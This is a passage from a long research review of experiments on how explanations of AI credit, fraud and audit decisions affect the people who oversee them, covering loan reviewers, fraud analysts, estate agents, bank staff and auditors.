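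People who saw the rule were the most likely to say that they had enough information, but they were the worst at judging the decisions. Belton and colleagues also point to a gap between confidence and performance, but their evidence for this is weaker because they asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". People can feel confident about challenging the errors they notice and still notice fewer errors.

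Understanding the algorithm also did not protect people from accepting its mistakes. Those who saw an explanation of its logic were far more likely to know which factor mattered most, since the explanation included this. The paper describes another comprehension question as being about debt collection accounts, but the FCA annex words it as a question about income, so its results are hard to interpret. In every group, fewer than half knew that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for a human to review, although everyone was told that it did not decide alone. Those who knew this had a reason to accept a rejection, since a credit officer had presumably looked at the application.

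An earlier experiment included a group that saw no explanation, which the FCA's experiment lacks. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit. A hundred saw no explanation, and the others saw a full points system, SHAP attributions or counterfactuals. People shown attributions felt better able than those shown no explanation to change their application so that it would succeed (4.46 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). But when tested on two questions, they averaged 0.55 correct answers against 0.49, a difference that could be chance. People shown the points system averaged 1.36. The correct answer to one question was counterintuitive, because the applicant had to ask for more money to improve his chances, so the test partly measured whether an explanation could overcome common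 sense.

The points system's success is consistent with the harm done by the FCA's rule, because John-Mathews tested whether people could predict the algorithm, while Belton and colleagues tested whether they could tell when it was wrong. Someone who knows the rule can predict the algorithm perfectly and still fail to notice its mistakes, as happened with the apartment formula.

### What consumers say they prefer

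Most preference studies ask people to choose between explanations but do not check how people use them. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports two such studies, with 216 and 960 Americans. When an imaginary customer had been refused a loan, respondents had no clear preference between counterfactuals and rankings of the most important factors. When the loan had been granted, they preferred the rankings. They generally preferred six factors to three, and specific facts to broad categories. For a refused mortgage, the estimates imply that a typical respondent would choose the specific version about four times in five.

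Other studies also find that people prefer more detail. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), people compared a bare statement, such as that they would still get the loan if they asked for $65,000, with one that added a reason, such as a fair credit score. They found the fuller version more useful in 69% of choices about accepted loans and 80% of those about rejected ones. But preferences differ between people and situations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) compared six styles of explanation in settings that included a refused loan. Contrastive explanations, which theorists often recommend, were not the favourites overall. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked people which of two suggested changes they would rather make after a credit rejection. Weights fitted to each person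 predicted their choices much better than measures that favour the smallest change.

These preferences partly match what worked in the FCA's experiment. The data list gave six specific facts, which is close to what Ramon and colleagues' respondents liked. But it gave no reason for the decision, and participants noticed, with more than a third not agreeing that they had enough information. A lender that chose its explanation by customer satisfaction would probably add the rule, and its customers would then contest fewer of its mistakes.

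### From customers to paid overseers

The harm done by the rule could well carry over to loan officers. Their job already includes checking that decisions comply with policy, so a displayed rule may draw them even more strongly towards asking whether the algorithm followed it. The same goes for facts that an explanation leaves out. An officer who works from a list of the factors used has no prompt to look for an income that the model ignored. Against this, she knows from experience how much a high income should offset one debt collection account, which most participants had to guess. (The next section but one covers experiments with professionals.)

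The high detection rate for wrong data probably does not carry over to officers. Participants knew that their profile was true, much as real customers know their own finances. An officer often has only the file, and if the file contains the credit agency's mistake, the explanation will match it. Officers also see far more than five cases, most of them decided correctly, and have to catch mistaken approvals, which customers have no reason to challenge and which this experiment did not include.

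## Economic experiments with money at stake

The FCA paid its participants for correct answers, but no participant was denied a real credit card for accepting a faulty rejection. Economists prefer to attach real consequences to the decision itself. A participant who backs the wrong borrower loses money, and in one experiment the choice could determine whether a real applicant got a loan.

Researchers can also use money to find out what people believe. People's earnings don't depend on how trustworthy they rate a system on a questionnaire, but a bonus for correctly estimating its accuracy gives them a reason to answer honestly. Payments can also measure confidence. Suppose a reviewer can win £5 if her decision turns out to be right, or swap that for a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning £5. If she refuses a ticket with a 70% chance but accepts one with an 80% chance, she must think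 her chance of being right is between 70% and 80%.

Researchers can measure how much a participant would pay for an explanation with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The participant names the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a random price. She buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than her own figure, so she does best by naming what the explanation is truly worth to her. If it is worth 30 cents and she names 20, she misses a bargain whenever the price falls between 20 and 30. If she names 40, she overpays whenever the price falls between 30 and 40.

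*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports that people would pay more for an algorithm's investment advice when it came with an explanation. The increase was clear for explanations of the model as a whole and performance-based explanations, but only marginally significant for feature-based ones. Paying more shows that people want explained advice, but the explanations may not make them any better at judging it.

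### The investment game

For *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 people on Prolific play an investment game, which economists use to study trust between strangers. An investor and a borrower each start with 10 units of money. The investor can keep her 10 units or send them to the borrower. If she sends them, the researchers double them, so the borrower has 30 units. The borrower then chooses whether to send 10 back, and the researchers double those as well.

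| | Investor ends with | Borrower ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps her money | 10 | 10 |
| She invests and the borrower repays | 20 | 20 |
| She invests and the borrower does not repay | 0 | 30 |

If the chance of repayment is p, investing earns 20p on average. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about average earnings, should invest when 20p > 10, or p > 50%.

Participants read that a borrower would "most likely" repay whenever the model put the chance above 50%, so a risk-neutral investor who trusted the model had only to follow it. Other investors could sensibly depart from it. An investor who values money by its square root would invest only if p × √20 > √10, where p is the chance of repayment. She therefore needs a chance above about 71%, and here too her caution can look like distrust of the AI. Someone who cares about the borrower's income might invest even below 50%,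 since the borrower gains whether or not the loan is repaid.

All participants played the investor. The borrowers came from an earlier study, where they had already committed to repaying or not. Investors saw ten facts about each borrower: gender, whether the person had older or younger siblings, and scores for patience, competitiveness and five standard personality traits, including agreeableness. Bauer and colleagues wanted facts that predict repayment but that people have few firm opinions about. The model used these facts and predicted correctly for 69.8% of the borrowers in the experiment.

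Participants first judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 new ones with the AI's prediction. For 301 participants, the prediction came with LIME attributions, shown as a green or red bar beside each trait to indicate how strongly it had counted for or against repayment. The other 306, the score-only arm, saw just the prediction. Everyone then judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI, and without being told they were the same people. Participants learned no outcomes until the end, when the researchers paid them for a few of their decisions. This added an average of $1.52 to a $4 fee, so the stakes were small.

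### How explanations changed what people looked at

The researchers estimated how much each trait affected a participant's chance of investing, then compared how these weights changed in the two arms.

Seeing a bare prediction led people to put less weight on every trait, though only three of the decreases were statistically significant. Explanations drew attention back to particular traits. The bars showed competitiveness as a strong sign against repayment, and its weight more than tripled. Patience counted in a borrower's favour, and its weight almost doubled. People had relied most on agreeableness, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the prediction, and its weight fell by 45%.

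The figure for competitiveness is so large partly because people initially gave the trait little weight. An earlier version of the paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's *Expl(AI)ned* (2021), reports the same effect in percentage points, with explanations lowering the chance of investing by a further 7.9 points for each standard deviation of competitiveness.

People who saw explanations also gave 27% less weight to the AI's prediction. In the earlier version, they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to follow a prediction that the borrower would repay. This is evidence against the fear that explanations simply make people accept more of an AI's output. But the weights don't measure whether the investors' decisions improved. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so some of the predictions they no longer followed were probably correct.

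They did not trust the AI less. In their appendix, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz describe paying participants for good guesses about the share of its predictions that had been right. The average guess was 72% with explanations and 71% without, both close to the truth. (The appendix puts the permitted error at 20 percentage points in one place and 10 in another. With a margin of 20 points, the guess is a rather blunt measure.)

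The earlier version also reports that explanations made participants warier of men, whom the model rated as less likely to repay. The published paper does not interpret this result, because participants in the two arms already treated gender differently before anyone saw the AI. I think that is the right decision, but it leaves open whether an explanation can teach reviewers to discriminate, which matters to lenders.

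### What people kept when the AI was gone

Participants judged the same ten borrowers before and after using the AI, so differences between borrowers could not explain a change in their decisions. The weights they gave to the borrowers' traits changed significantly between the two rounds in the LIME arm, but not in the score-only arm. Participants in the LIME arm had picked up part of the model's way of judging borrowers and kept using it after the bars disappeared.

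Bauer and colleagues found that explanations changed people's lasting beliefs selectively, in line with confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. While the bars were on the screen, people adjusted even when the bars contradicted their beliefs, as with agreeableness, but the lasting changes came where an explanation supported an existing belief. A rational learner who had seen no outcomes would have no reason to believe the model only when it agreed with her.

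Suppose a loan officer gives too much weight to applicants' frequent job changes and too little to their existing debts. A model that uses both factors gives her dozens of explanations a week. Whenever she sees that job changes counted against someone, she becomes surer of her view, but she does not revise her opinion of debt. Her original mistake gets worse even though the explanations describe the model accurately.

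The second study tested whether explanations also change how people who know the subject weigh information. The researchers recruited 153 German property professionals through a trade association and asked them to estimate the listing prices of real apartments. Some had no help, some saw the AI's price, and some saw the price with SHAP attributions. The results were broadly similar, so experience did not prevent the effect. The paper also reports that changed beliefs carried over to related decisions. Its fictional example is a loan officer who learns that phone-charging habits predict creditworthiness and begins to judge his daughter's new boyfriend by them.

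This complicates the case for human oversight. A second opinion is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the model's, and an overseer who absorbs the model's reasoning will share some of its errors. In the pilot for the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people's first estimates also moved towards those of the formula they had seen. A bank may welcome an overseer learning from a model that judges better than she does, but it should not then count her agreement as independent confirmation.

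### Knowing when to hand over a case

An explanation can also change how people judge themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this in two experiments in which professionals decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They could not see the AI's answer beforehand or reverse the choice afterwards, so each choice depended on whether they trusted the AI's judgement more than their own.

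In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents priced four apartments in large cities. A price counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the listing, and the ten agents with the most accurate predictions won €50 each. All agents first saw three example apartments with the AI's predictions. A computer assigned some of them to see the model's overall logic too, in graphs of how the predicted price changed with living space, year of construction and six other features. Nobody saw an explanation for the apartments they had to price or delegate.

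The second experiment asked people in finance and insurance to predict whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans from Lending Club. The researchers recruited 200 on Prolific and kept 152 after excluding those who had not paid attention.

| | Estate agents, black box | Estate agents, explained | Finance workers, black box | Finance workers, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of own accuracy | 43 points | 29 points | 12 points | 4 points |
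| Cases delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Result of the combined predictions | average error €335,000 | average error €184,000 | 63.2% correct | 66.0% correct |

All of these differences between the black-box and explained groups are statistically significant. The agents who saw the explanation assessed themselves more accurately because they were more modest, expecting to get 44% of prices right, compared with 54% in the black-box group. Their actual accuracy was 14%, compared with 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their opinion of the AI did not differ significantly either. The paper concludes that explanations help people recognise what they are bad at and hand those cases over.

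I find the increase in delegation convincing, but the evidence that the agents chose the right apartments to delegate is weaker. For one of the four apartments, they had to choose before seeing any details, so they could not know whether it would be difficult. The regression estimates allow a comparison of the errors on apartments that agents kept for themselves:

| | Average error compared with black-box agents who saw the details first |
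|---|---|
| Black box, chose without details | €139,000 lower |
| Explained, chose without details | €138,000 lower |
| Explained, saw the details first | €174,000 lower |

Among agents who had seen the explanation, looking at the apartment before choosing lowered the error by only about €35,000. More surprisingly, agents in the black-box group who had seen the details did worse on the apartments they kept than when they chose without any information. They may have been drawn to apartments they wrongly thought they understood, which would fit the paper's account of overconfidence. The difference may also be noise, as it is only marginally significant and a few expensive apartments can dominate averages of this size.

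Both groups of agents would have done better by delegating every case to the AI, since its average error across all the apartments was about €114,000. On average, they expected the AI to be right 16 percentage points more often than they were, yet they handled about half the cases themselves. Some may have wanted to stay in control, or believed that their knowledge of a particular city gave them an advantage over the model.

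With 30 loans per person, the second experiment could test whether people knew which cases they were bad at. A separate group had already judged the loans without AI, and the researchers used its results to divide them:

| | Accuracy of people without AI | Confidence, black box | Confidence, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

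Explanations lowered confidence on both kinds of loan, but more on the harder ones, so the gap in confidence between easier and harder loans grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. This was an improvement, but the gap in accuracy was 34 points, so people still had little idea which loans they would get wrong. They were already underconfident on the easier loans, and the explanations made this slightly worse.

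Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who found it very similar. The researchers did not assign people to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

This experiment and the investment game measured different things, so their results can both be true, even though people's lasting beliefs in the game changed only when an explanation agreed with them. An officer who discovers that the model reasons differently may begin to doubt herself without adopting its reasoning. *Knowing (Not) to Know* found no sign that the explanations had taught people to make better predictions. The scope of the explanations may also matter, since those in *Knowing (Not) to Know* covered the whole model, while the LIME bars covered one borrower at a time.

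Delegation is more like a bank's decision about which applications its staff should review than like the review itself. The benefit also depended on these professionals overestimating themselves and on the AI being better than they were. If the model had learned a spurious pattern, an officer who noticed that its logic differed from hers would be right to stay confident in her own judgment, and an explanation that made her doubt herself would lead her to rely too much on the model. Neither experiment included a faulty model of that kind.

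### Real loans and explanations people could refuse

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which many participants decided for themselves whether to see an explanation, whereas the researchers decided this in all the experiments so far. The experiment involved a private lender's real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Under Chan's registered plan, participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The lender would act on a randomly selected response, so each participant had a small chance of deciding a real loan.

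According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary from the online research library Altiorem, the neutral group received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while the lender-aligned group's $1 bonus depended on repayment.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarises a December 2025 version of the paper, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. Tying pay to repayment made people more likely to look at the score and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem puts the drop in looking at explanations at 8.8 percentage points, and the Institute puts it at about 10 points in a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness.

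Some explanations showed that the AI had counted race and gender against the high-risk borrower. People who saw this became 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem describes the change as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. The effect remained when Chan controlled for participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy, which he had measured with paid estimates. Participants seem to have overridden the AI because they thought the penalty was unfair rather than because they thought the prediction was wrong.

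Because the AI had recommended the profit-maximising choice, a bank that audits its reviewers by default rates would count these overrides as mistakes.

Chan also varied what the explanations could reveal. In one version, he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even. The two pay groups then avoided explanations at almost the same rate. The gap between them also narrowed when participants heard that the explanation would cover only financial factors.

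He interprets the pattern as wilful ignorance. A participant who earns more if the loan is repaid would like to follow the AI. If she learns that it penalised a woman for being a woman, she has to give up some expected money or knowingly go along with discrimination. If she doesn't look, she can take the profitable decision and still think of herself as fair. (Economists call this "moral wiggle room".)

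Choosing not to find out may protect people's opinion of themselves, but others punished them more for it. In a further part of the experiment, participants could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. According to Altiorem, they took 13.3% of earnings from lender-aligned participants who had accepted biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out.

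### What an explanation is worth to someone who knows more

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants earned money for predicting whether a past borrower had repaid, and named a price for an explanation of the AI's rating. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in his employment. Participants then learned, from information the AI did not have, that he had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate and had not lost his job.

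This makes the explanation more valuable, for reasons that are easier to see with numbers. (The ones below are invented.) Suppose the label came either from the employment gap or from the borrower's debts, and both are equally likely. A correct prediction earns $1. The chance that he repays is:

| Reason for the "high risk" label | If you know nothing about the gap | If you know he was studying |
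|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 30% | 80% |
| Debts | 30% | 30% |

Someone who knows nothing about the gap should predict default whatever the reason for the label. They will be right 70% of the time with or without the explanation, so they should pay nothing for it.

Once you know about the certificate, the reason matters. If the AI marked him down for the gap, it made a mistake that you can correct. If it marked him down for his debts, the certificate doesn't change anything. Without the explanation, you have to average the two cases:

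0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

Your best guess is that he will repay, and you will be right only 55% of the time. With the explanation, you predict repayment if the gap was the reason (right 80% of the time) and default if it was debt (right 70% of the time):

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75%

The explanation raises your chance of being right by 20 percentage points, so it is now worth 20 cents. You can use it to judge whether your private information is a reason to correct this particular label.

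Chan's participants moved in the opposite direction. The price they would pay fell by 25.6% after they received the private information. It rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial explained the logic.

To value the explanation correctly, a participant has to imagine each thing it could reveal, work out what she would do in each case, and notice that her decisions would differ. Chan calls not doing this a failure of contingent reasoning. Participants seem instead to have thought that they now knew more about the borrower and so needed less help.

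That thought is often sensible. If the private information had been that a wealthy relative guaranteed the whole loan, you could predict repayment whatever the reason for the label, and the explanation would be useless. Private information makes an explanation more useful only when the reason for the label could still change the decision.

Part of the fall may have come from people losing interest when they were asked for a price a second time. The rise after the tutorial makes this unlikely to be the only cause. But people could also infer from a tutorial on why an explanation is valuable that a higher price is the right answer, so the rise may overstate how much they had understood.

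The result complicates a common defence of human oversight, that staff have information the model lacks. A loan officer with a letter about an applicant's studies has the most to gain from seeing the model's explanation, but if she behaves like Chan's participants, she will be less inclined to look at it.

### Wilful ignorance or something simpler

Most people who declined an explanation in the main experiment probably did so for reasons other than protecting their conscience. About 55% didn't look, and tying pay to repayment changed that figure by only nine or ten points. Some people with neutral pay may also have been avoiding unpleasant news, but many participants presumably didn't care about the explanation because they could already see from the risk score which borrower was safer.

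Reading also takes effort, and people who do short paid tasks online have a reason to hurry, but both pay groups had the same amount to read. Higher rewards usually lead people to check more. In a maze task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, participants relied less on wrong AI answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Chan's lender-aligned participants sought out the score more often, so they were willing to look at information that might earn them money.

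The best evidence for wilful ignorance is that the two pay groups behaved almost alike when the explanation was about phone numbers. If people whose pay depended on repayment were indifferent to everything but the score, they should have ignored that explanation just as readily, and the groups should have differed there too.

The closing of the gap isn't quite decisive, because either group's share could have changed. Suppose that 50% of the neutral group and 41% of the lender-aligned group look at the explanation when it involves race and gender. If both figures are 50% when it concerns phone numbers, the lender-aligned group had been avoiding the truth about discrimination. If both are 41%, the neutral group had been unusually keen to learn about discrimination, perhaps from curiosity or a concern for fairness, and the lender-aligned group had not been avoiding that information in particular.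 Telling these cases apart requires the share in each group, not only the difference between them.

The undervaluation in the second experiment is a third possible reason for low demand overall. It has nothing to do with conscience, so it doesn't explain why the difference between the pay groups depended on race and gender.

For a bank, the distinction affects the remedy. If reviewers are merely indifferent or busy, showing the reasons by default instead of behind a button would probably be enough. If they avoid reasons that might trouble them, the button will go unused in the cases where discrimination is most likely, and a bonus tied to repayment will make this worse. Showing the reasons by default would help then too, but the bank would also have to accept the overrides that follow, some of which will cost it money. Loan officers may respond differently from Chan's online participants,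 since they make such decisions every day and may have to justify them to an auditor. (The next section covers a European study of discriminatory advice.)

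## Experiments with fraud analysts, auditors and bank staff

Of the participants in these experiments, fraud analysts come closest to doing oversight full time, because they spend the day on cases that a model has flagged.

### How an analyst reviews an alert

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer screens card payments for fraud. A model gives every payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves the 82% of payments that score under 500 and declines the 3% that score above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, plus some flagged by the retailer's own rules, so most of their cases are those where the model's prediction is least certain.

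The analyst sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Escalation usually produces the right answer, but it takes about ten minutes. An explanation, if shown, lists the six inputs that moved the score most, with those that pointed towards fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green.

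Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at three Dutch banks for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* and describe a similar process in money-laundering review. At one bank, investigators receive SHAP output with each transaction the model flags. Another bank combines fixed rules with several models, one of which filters out likely false alarms. Its analysts then compare the remaining alerts with other sources.

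A fraud score in the middle band doesn't recommend approving or declining the payment, so analysts have no advice to follow or override. Experiments on fraud review therefore measure how many frauds analysts catch and how many honest customers they turn away, and provide little direct evidence about over-reliance.

### Alert review with and without SHAP

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested a simplified version of this job. The 159 participants were nearly all students, and none were bank staff, although van Ipenburg works at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. The "alerts" they processed were predictions about people's incomes and pupils' maths results. All participants saw the model's confidence score.

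In the income experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classed each of ten people as earning more than $50,000. They judged each person first with the confidence score alone and then again with SHAP attributions. Their accuracy was 59% without attributions and 61% with them (p = 0.35). Weerts and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, and concluded that the true effect was less than five percentage points either way.

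An equivalence test is stronger evidence than an ordinary null result, which may only mean that the sample was too small. But this test treats 978 pairs of answers as independent, although each student gave about ten. The students also saw the attributions just after committing to an answer, and people tend to stick to an answer once they have committed to it, as the veterinary radiologists did.

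The experiment on maths results avoided this problem by showing all the information at once. Its 57 participants saw some cases with SHAP and others without. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but the confidence interval runs from half the odds of a correct answer to 2.6 times the odds, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

According to their written reasons, participants in the income experiment relied most on the facts of the case and next on the model's confidence score. Weerts and colleagues find the reliance on confidence scores worrying because such scores are often badly calibrated. When an attribution matched the students' intuition, they took it as a sign that the prediction was correct. When it looked odd, they mentally adjusted the score. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, which seemed backwards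 to them.

Attributions also drew attention to facts that people otherwise rarely mentioned. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP attributions mentioned the number of absences, compared with two of the 20 who didn't. As in the investment game, explanations changed what people considered, but here there is no sign that their judgements improved.

### Two tests with the same three fraud analysts

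*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with professional analysts reviewing real payments. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Three analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well. They then reviewed 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees. The researchers selected the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

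Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, brought back the same analysts and changed the test to match their job more closely. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among payments that analysts review. The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each arm and could escalate a payment. One placebo arm showed random inputs, and another showed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. In every arm, the analysts answered the same questions after each decision, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

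The researchers also measured financial losses. On a $100 payment, they counted an approved fraud as a loss of $300, to cover the goods, the card companies' charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They counted a declined honest payment as a loss of $80, because half of these customers would not complete the purchase (0.5 × $100) and a tenth would take away future business worth $300 (0.1 × $300). The last column below gives the total loss as a share of what the retailer would earn from its honest customers if nobody made a mistake.

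| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: frauds caught | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: frauds caught | 2022: seconds | 2022: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 36% | 60 | 76.6% | 49% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Score | 51.0% | 25% | 45 | 82.2% | 49% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31% | 46 | 81.9% | 38% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 26% | 43 | 80.9% | 41% | 66 | 10.0% |
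| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27% | 50 | 83.2% | 39% | 58 | 11.6% |
| Score and random inputs | – | – | – | 82.7% | 39% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | – | – | – | 81.2% | 30% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 test, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to win back much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves report that it was not. (Pooling the three explanation methods gives a gain of about seven points over the score alone, with a p-value of roughly 0.06.)

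In the 2022 test, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and cut escalations from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. Explanations did not improve accuracy further, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. Neither the score nor the explanations significantly reduced the retailer's losses. The score raised accuracy mainly by helping analysts approve honest payments, and mistakes on those cost little compared with missed frauds.

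### Why the two tests disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial share of frauds distorted the earlier result. Analysts used to seeing mostly honest payments will approve too many when half are fraudulent.

Applying the 2021 error rates to a queue with 15% fraud checks part of this. Accuracy would be about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The explanation arms would overtake the data-only arm, which reverses one of the main conclusions of the 2021 study. But the score alone would still come last, so it must have succeeded in 2022 because the analysts made different decisions. With the score, they wrongly declined 12% of honest payments in 2022, compared with almost 20% in 2021.

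Some of that change may be due to chance. The 2021 percentages imply that the score arm had 104 frauds among 196 payments, while the data-only arm had 92 among 200. Analysts missed most frauds whatever information they saw, so the score arm's higher share of frauds lowered its accuracy. If both arms had had the same share of frauds, the gap would have been about seven points instead of 11.

A more serious weakness of both studies is that every analyst worked through the stages in the same order (data, then score, then explanations), because three analysts were too few to split between conditions. Practice may account for some of the time analysts saved with the score in 2022, but not for their slowdown when explanations were added, since practice should have made them faster.

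The times in the 2022 test appear to include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. If so, fewer escalations account for 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. The analysts themselves would have spent about 38 seconds reviewing with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation.

The share of frauds that analysts caught fell from 49% with the score to about 39% with explanations. The difference was not significant and could be chance, but each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The fall was similar or larger in the placebo arms, so the content of the explanations probably did not cause it. Analysts may have become less suspicious as the experiment went on, or any extra panel on the screen may have distracted them.

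### What the analysts said

The analysts were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, and in 27% to 36% with real explanations. They also rated the information more highly when it included real explanations. They noticed when the explanations were random or irrelevant, and rated the information lower than when they had only the raw data, but they didn't escalate more payments with those explanations.

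In interviews, the three analysts described using the explanations differently. One used them as pointers to parts of the data, but how much care this analyst gave them depended on whether they regularly made sense. Another ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read and double-checked them, which took time, and expected to speed up if they proved reliable. At least some of the checking was probably more thorough than it would be at work, where the queue is longer.

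The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. One also asked for the important facts in a single window, to avoid scrolling. The analysts pointed out that in their normal job they get regular feedback, including examples of payments they misjudged. Neither experiment included such feedback, so the results can't show whether analysts would learn to use explanations better over several months.

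### Bank staff and discriminatory advice

Bank staff may also need to override an AI because its advice is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this for the European Commission in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources.

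Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done a task. Loan applicants had received 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and had decided how much to repay. A banker earned whatever one of her chosen borrowers had repaid. HR staff hired people for a five-minute adding task and earned money for each correct sum.

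Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told AI users which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Both AIs came with an explanation based on LIME that showed a grade, from two pluses to two minuses, beside each fact about the applicant. Users of the generic AI could see that it gave men a better grade than women.

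The study shows how professionals respond to a system whose discrimination they can see. Because both AI groups saw these grades, it can't show what explanations add, or how people would oversee an AI that didn't show its reasons.

Participants mostly relied on their own judgement. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and most would have earned more by always following the advice of whichever AI they had.

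This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italian applicants. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so the AI's bias was added to theirs.

Gaudeul and colleagues report these choices for lending and hiring together, so their results don't show whether bankers were more or less easily swayed than HR staff.

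According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override an AI, training, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The experiment supports this conclusion, but oversight may well have been better than automation. Although the experiment had no arm in which the generic AI decided alone, people followed the AI so loosely that they probably diluted its preference for men. Women still did worse than when there was no AI.

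The result also seems to conflict with Chan's finding that people treated borrowers more equally after an explanation revealed a penalty for race and gender, but Chan compared people who saw such an explanation with people who didn't. Users of the generic AI might have discriminated even more without the grades. Testing this would require a group that saw the AI's recommendations without the grades.

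Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Like the fraud analysts, they wanted to know whether their decisions had been right.

### Auditors and a disputed estimate

Auditors often rely on specialists for difficult estimates. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) asked 98 audit managers to review a fictional insurance company's reserve for future claims. The company's management put the reserve at $560 million, and the audit firm's specialist put it at $588 million. Management's figure was lower because management expected less driving after the pandemic, and so fewer accidents, than the specialist did.

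For some audit managers the specialist was a human team, and for others it was an AI system. The specialist's memo briefly outlined the method and assumptions, and some versions added a section on the specific factors behind the driving forecast. The managers then proposed an adjustment to the reserve, which would be an increase of $28 million if they fully accepted the specialist's figure.

| Average adjustment | Brief explanation | More specific explanation |
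|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

When the explanation was brief, auditors moved 69% of the way to the human specialist's figure but only 46% of the way to the AI's. When it was more specific, the two percentages were nearly equal. Commerford and Holman conclude that auditors judge evidence by its source when they have little information and on its merits when they have more.

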